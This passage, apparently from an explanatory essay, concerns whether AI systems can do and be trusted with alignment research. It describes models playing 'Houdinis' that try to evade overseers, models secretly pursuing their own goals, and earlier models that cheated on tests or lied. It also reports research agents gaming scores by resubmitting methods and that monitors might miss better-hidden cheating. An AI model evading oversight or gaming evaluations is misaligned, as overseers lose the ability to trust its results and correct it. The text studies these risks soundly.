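Smaller steps make each stage safer, but they require more stages, which adds chances to fail. Engels and colleagues find that a single stage is generally best if Houdinis, the models trying to evade oversight, have the advantage over equally capable overseers.

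These percentages are poor estimates of whether people could control a real AI system. Researchers told the models to play the villain, the games were simple, and the calculation assumes that the trend lines continue and that failures in different stages are independent. The results do show that the kind of task matters, and that oversight is most promising where the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more than the opponent as both improve.

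### Whether people can judge alignment research

Leike and Christiano's plan for delegating alignment research to AI requires people to judge the research, with AI help if necessary. Leike argued in his talk that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, because otherwise someone with a good idea couldn't convince colleagues of it and would have to wait for them to have the same idea.

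A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* answered the same argument by saying that the opposite danger is more likely, because people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. Formal proofs don't help much, because people still need an informal argument that the formal concepts match what they care about. This is a good objection, because researchers can convince each other of something false.

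The commenter cited the history of cryptography as evidence. The reply was that recognizing a good encryption method, an attack or a useful definition is clearly easier than coming up with one. In response, the commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning to recognize a good encryption method, and added that nobody can yet prove AES is secure. Both claims can be true, because each contribution may be easy to judge once someone has made it, while learning to judge a complete system well may take decades of such contributions.

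Wentworth expects delegation to fail mainly because people don't know what to look for. He thinks that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find defects he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers don't notice. Expert help may not be enough. If an AI system gave him a proof that a certain refrigerator best served his long-term values, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were correct.

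A commenter replied that researching popular products mostly turns up good ideas that the buyer would never have thought of, and that people gain enormously from relying on each other's work. Wentworth concedes that his claim would be hard to test, because that would take thorough research into many products. The commenter's reply is convincing for refrigerators, which still keep food cold despite hidden defects, but less so for an alignment method if one overlooked defect could be disastrous.

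The dispute also concerns what kind of field alignment research is. One commenter on Leike's post argued that work in mathematics and physics is easy to evaluate because those fields have robust definitions of what they study, and alignment lacks such definitions. The reply was that robust definitions are easier to recognize than to invent. In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith adds that much alignment research resembles biology or computer science, where people have a better record of evaluating work than in philosophy.

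*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why that record may not carry over. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. But releasing a powerful AI system to find out whether it is safe could cause the disaster that the research was supposed to prevent. So researchers have to judge whether a system is safe before they release it, using indirect evidence such as tests of honesty.

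Combining this evidence is hard even if each study is correct. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten independent studies each halve the odds of this. The risk falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies are worthless, the risk is about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written studies to be especially prone to shared errors, because the agents writing them share training data and methods. They argue that existing ways of splitting up work, including debate, don't solve this problem.

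The argument doesn't assume that the agents are trying to deceive anyone. Agents may make mistakes that human reviewers don't expect, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to a model that it is being tested. Agents that learn from human approval will also tend to keep the mistakes that reviewers overlook.

Another commenter on Leike's post suggested avoiding that last problem by training models to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding them for convincing reviewers. Imitation could still speed up the work considerably, but it would reproduce researchers' mistakes and offers no obvious way to produce research much better than theirs.

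Leike has become more optimistic since he first made his case. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that alignment increasingly looks solvable, though he also lists earlier reasoning models that cheated on tests or lied.

### Automated research on ten measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested automated alignment research in the most favourable case, where a benchmark can score the result. They chose ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests that a model obeys) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on ways to train a small model out of it:

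1. An agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results, then describes a new method in writing.
2. A monitoring model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scores the model on three to five benchmarks and disqualifies the method if the model's general abilities have clearly declined.

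The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which lowers the overall score when improvement is uneven. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another would score 8%, compared with an ordinary average of 32.5%.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly worked in open-ended audits where another model tried to provoke the failure over several turns. When the agents optimized only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalize.

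Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours per proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score was the highest of about 150, some of which were bound to be high by luck.

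The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. The researchers did not report a method from any of these attempts as their result, but an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might have escaped detection.

In a further test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Training on this data raised the model's score to 65% on an audit covering all ten failures. That is close to the 72% scored by the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent had optimized its data for the same kind of audit, so the comparison is weak evidence about failures the audit doesn't cover.

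These results are good evidence that AI systems can already do useful alignment research when people have a reliable way to score it. They don't settle the dispute between Leike and Wentworth, which is mainly about research that is harder to score. As Chen and colleagues point out, agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark. Such failures include those nobody has seen yet and those too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Failures that appear only over days of work may be measurable, but each test would take so long that agents could try far fewer ideas.

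Someone therefore has to decide which failures to measure and whether a benchmark captures them. If the town's engineers test only for bacteria, an AI system can improve every test result while lead still gets into the water. People chose the benchmarks in this experiment. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design such measures, and warn that a flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that optimizes for it.
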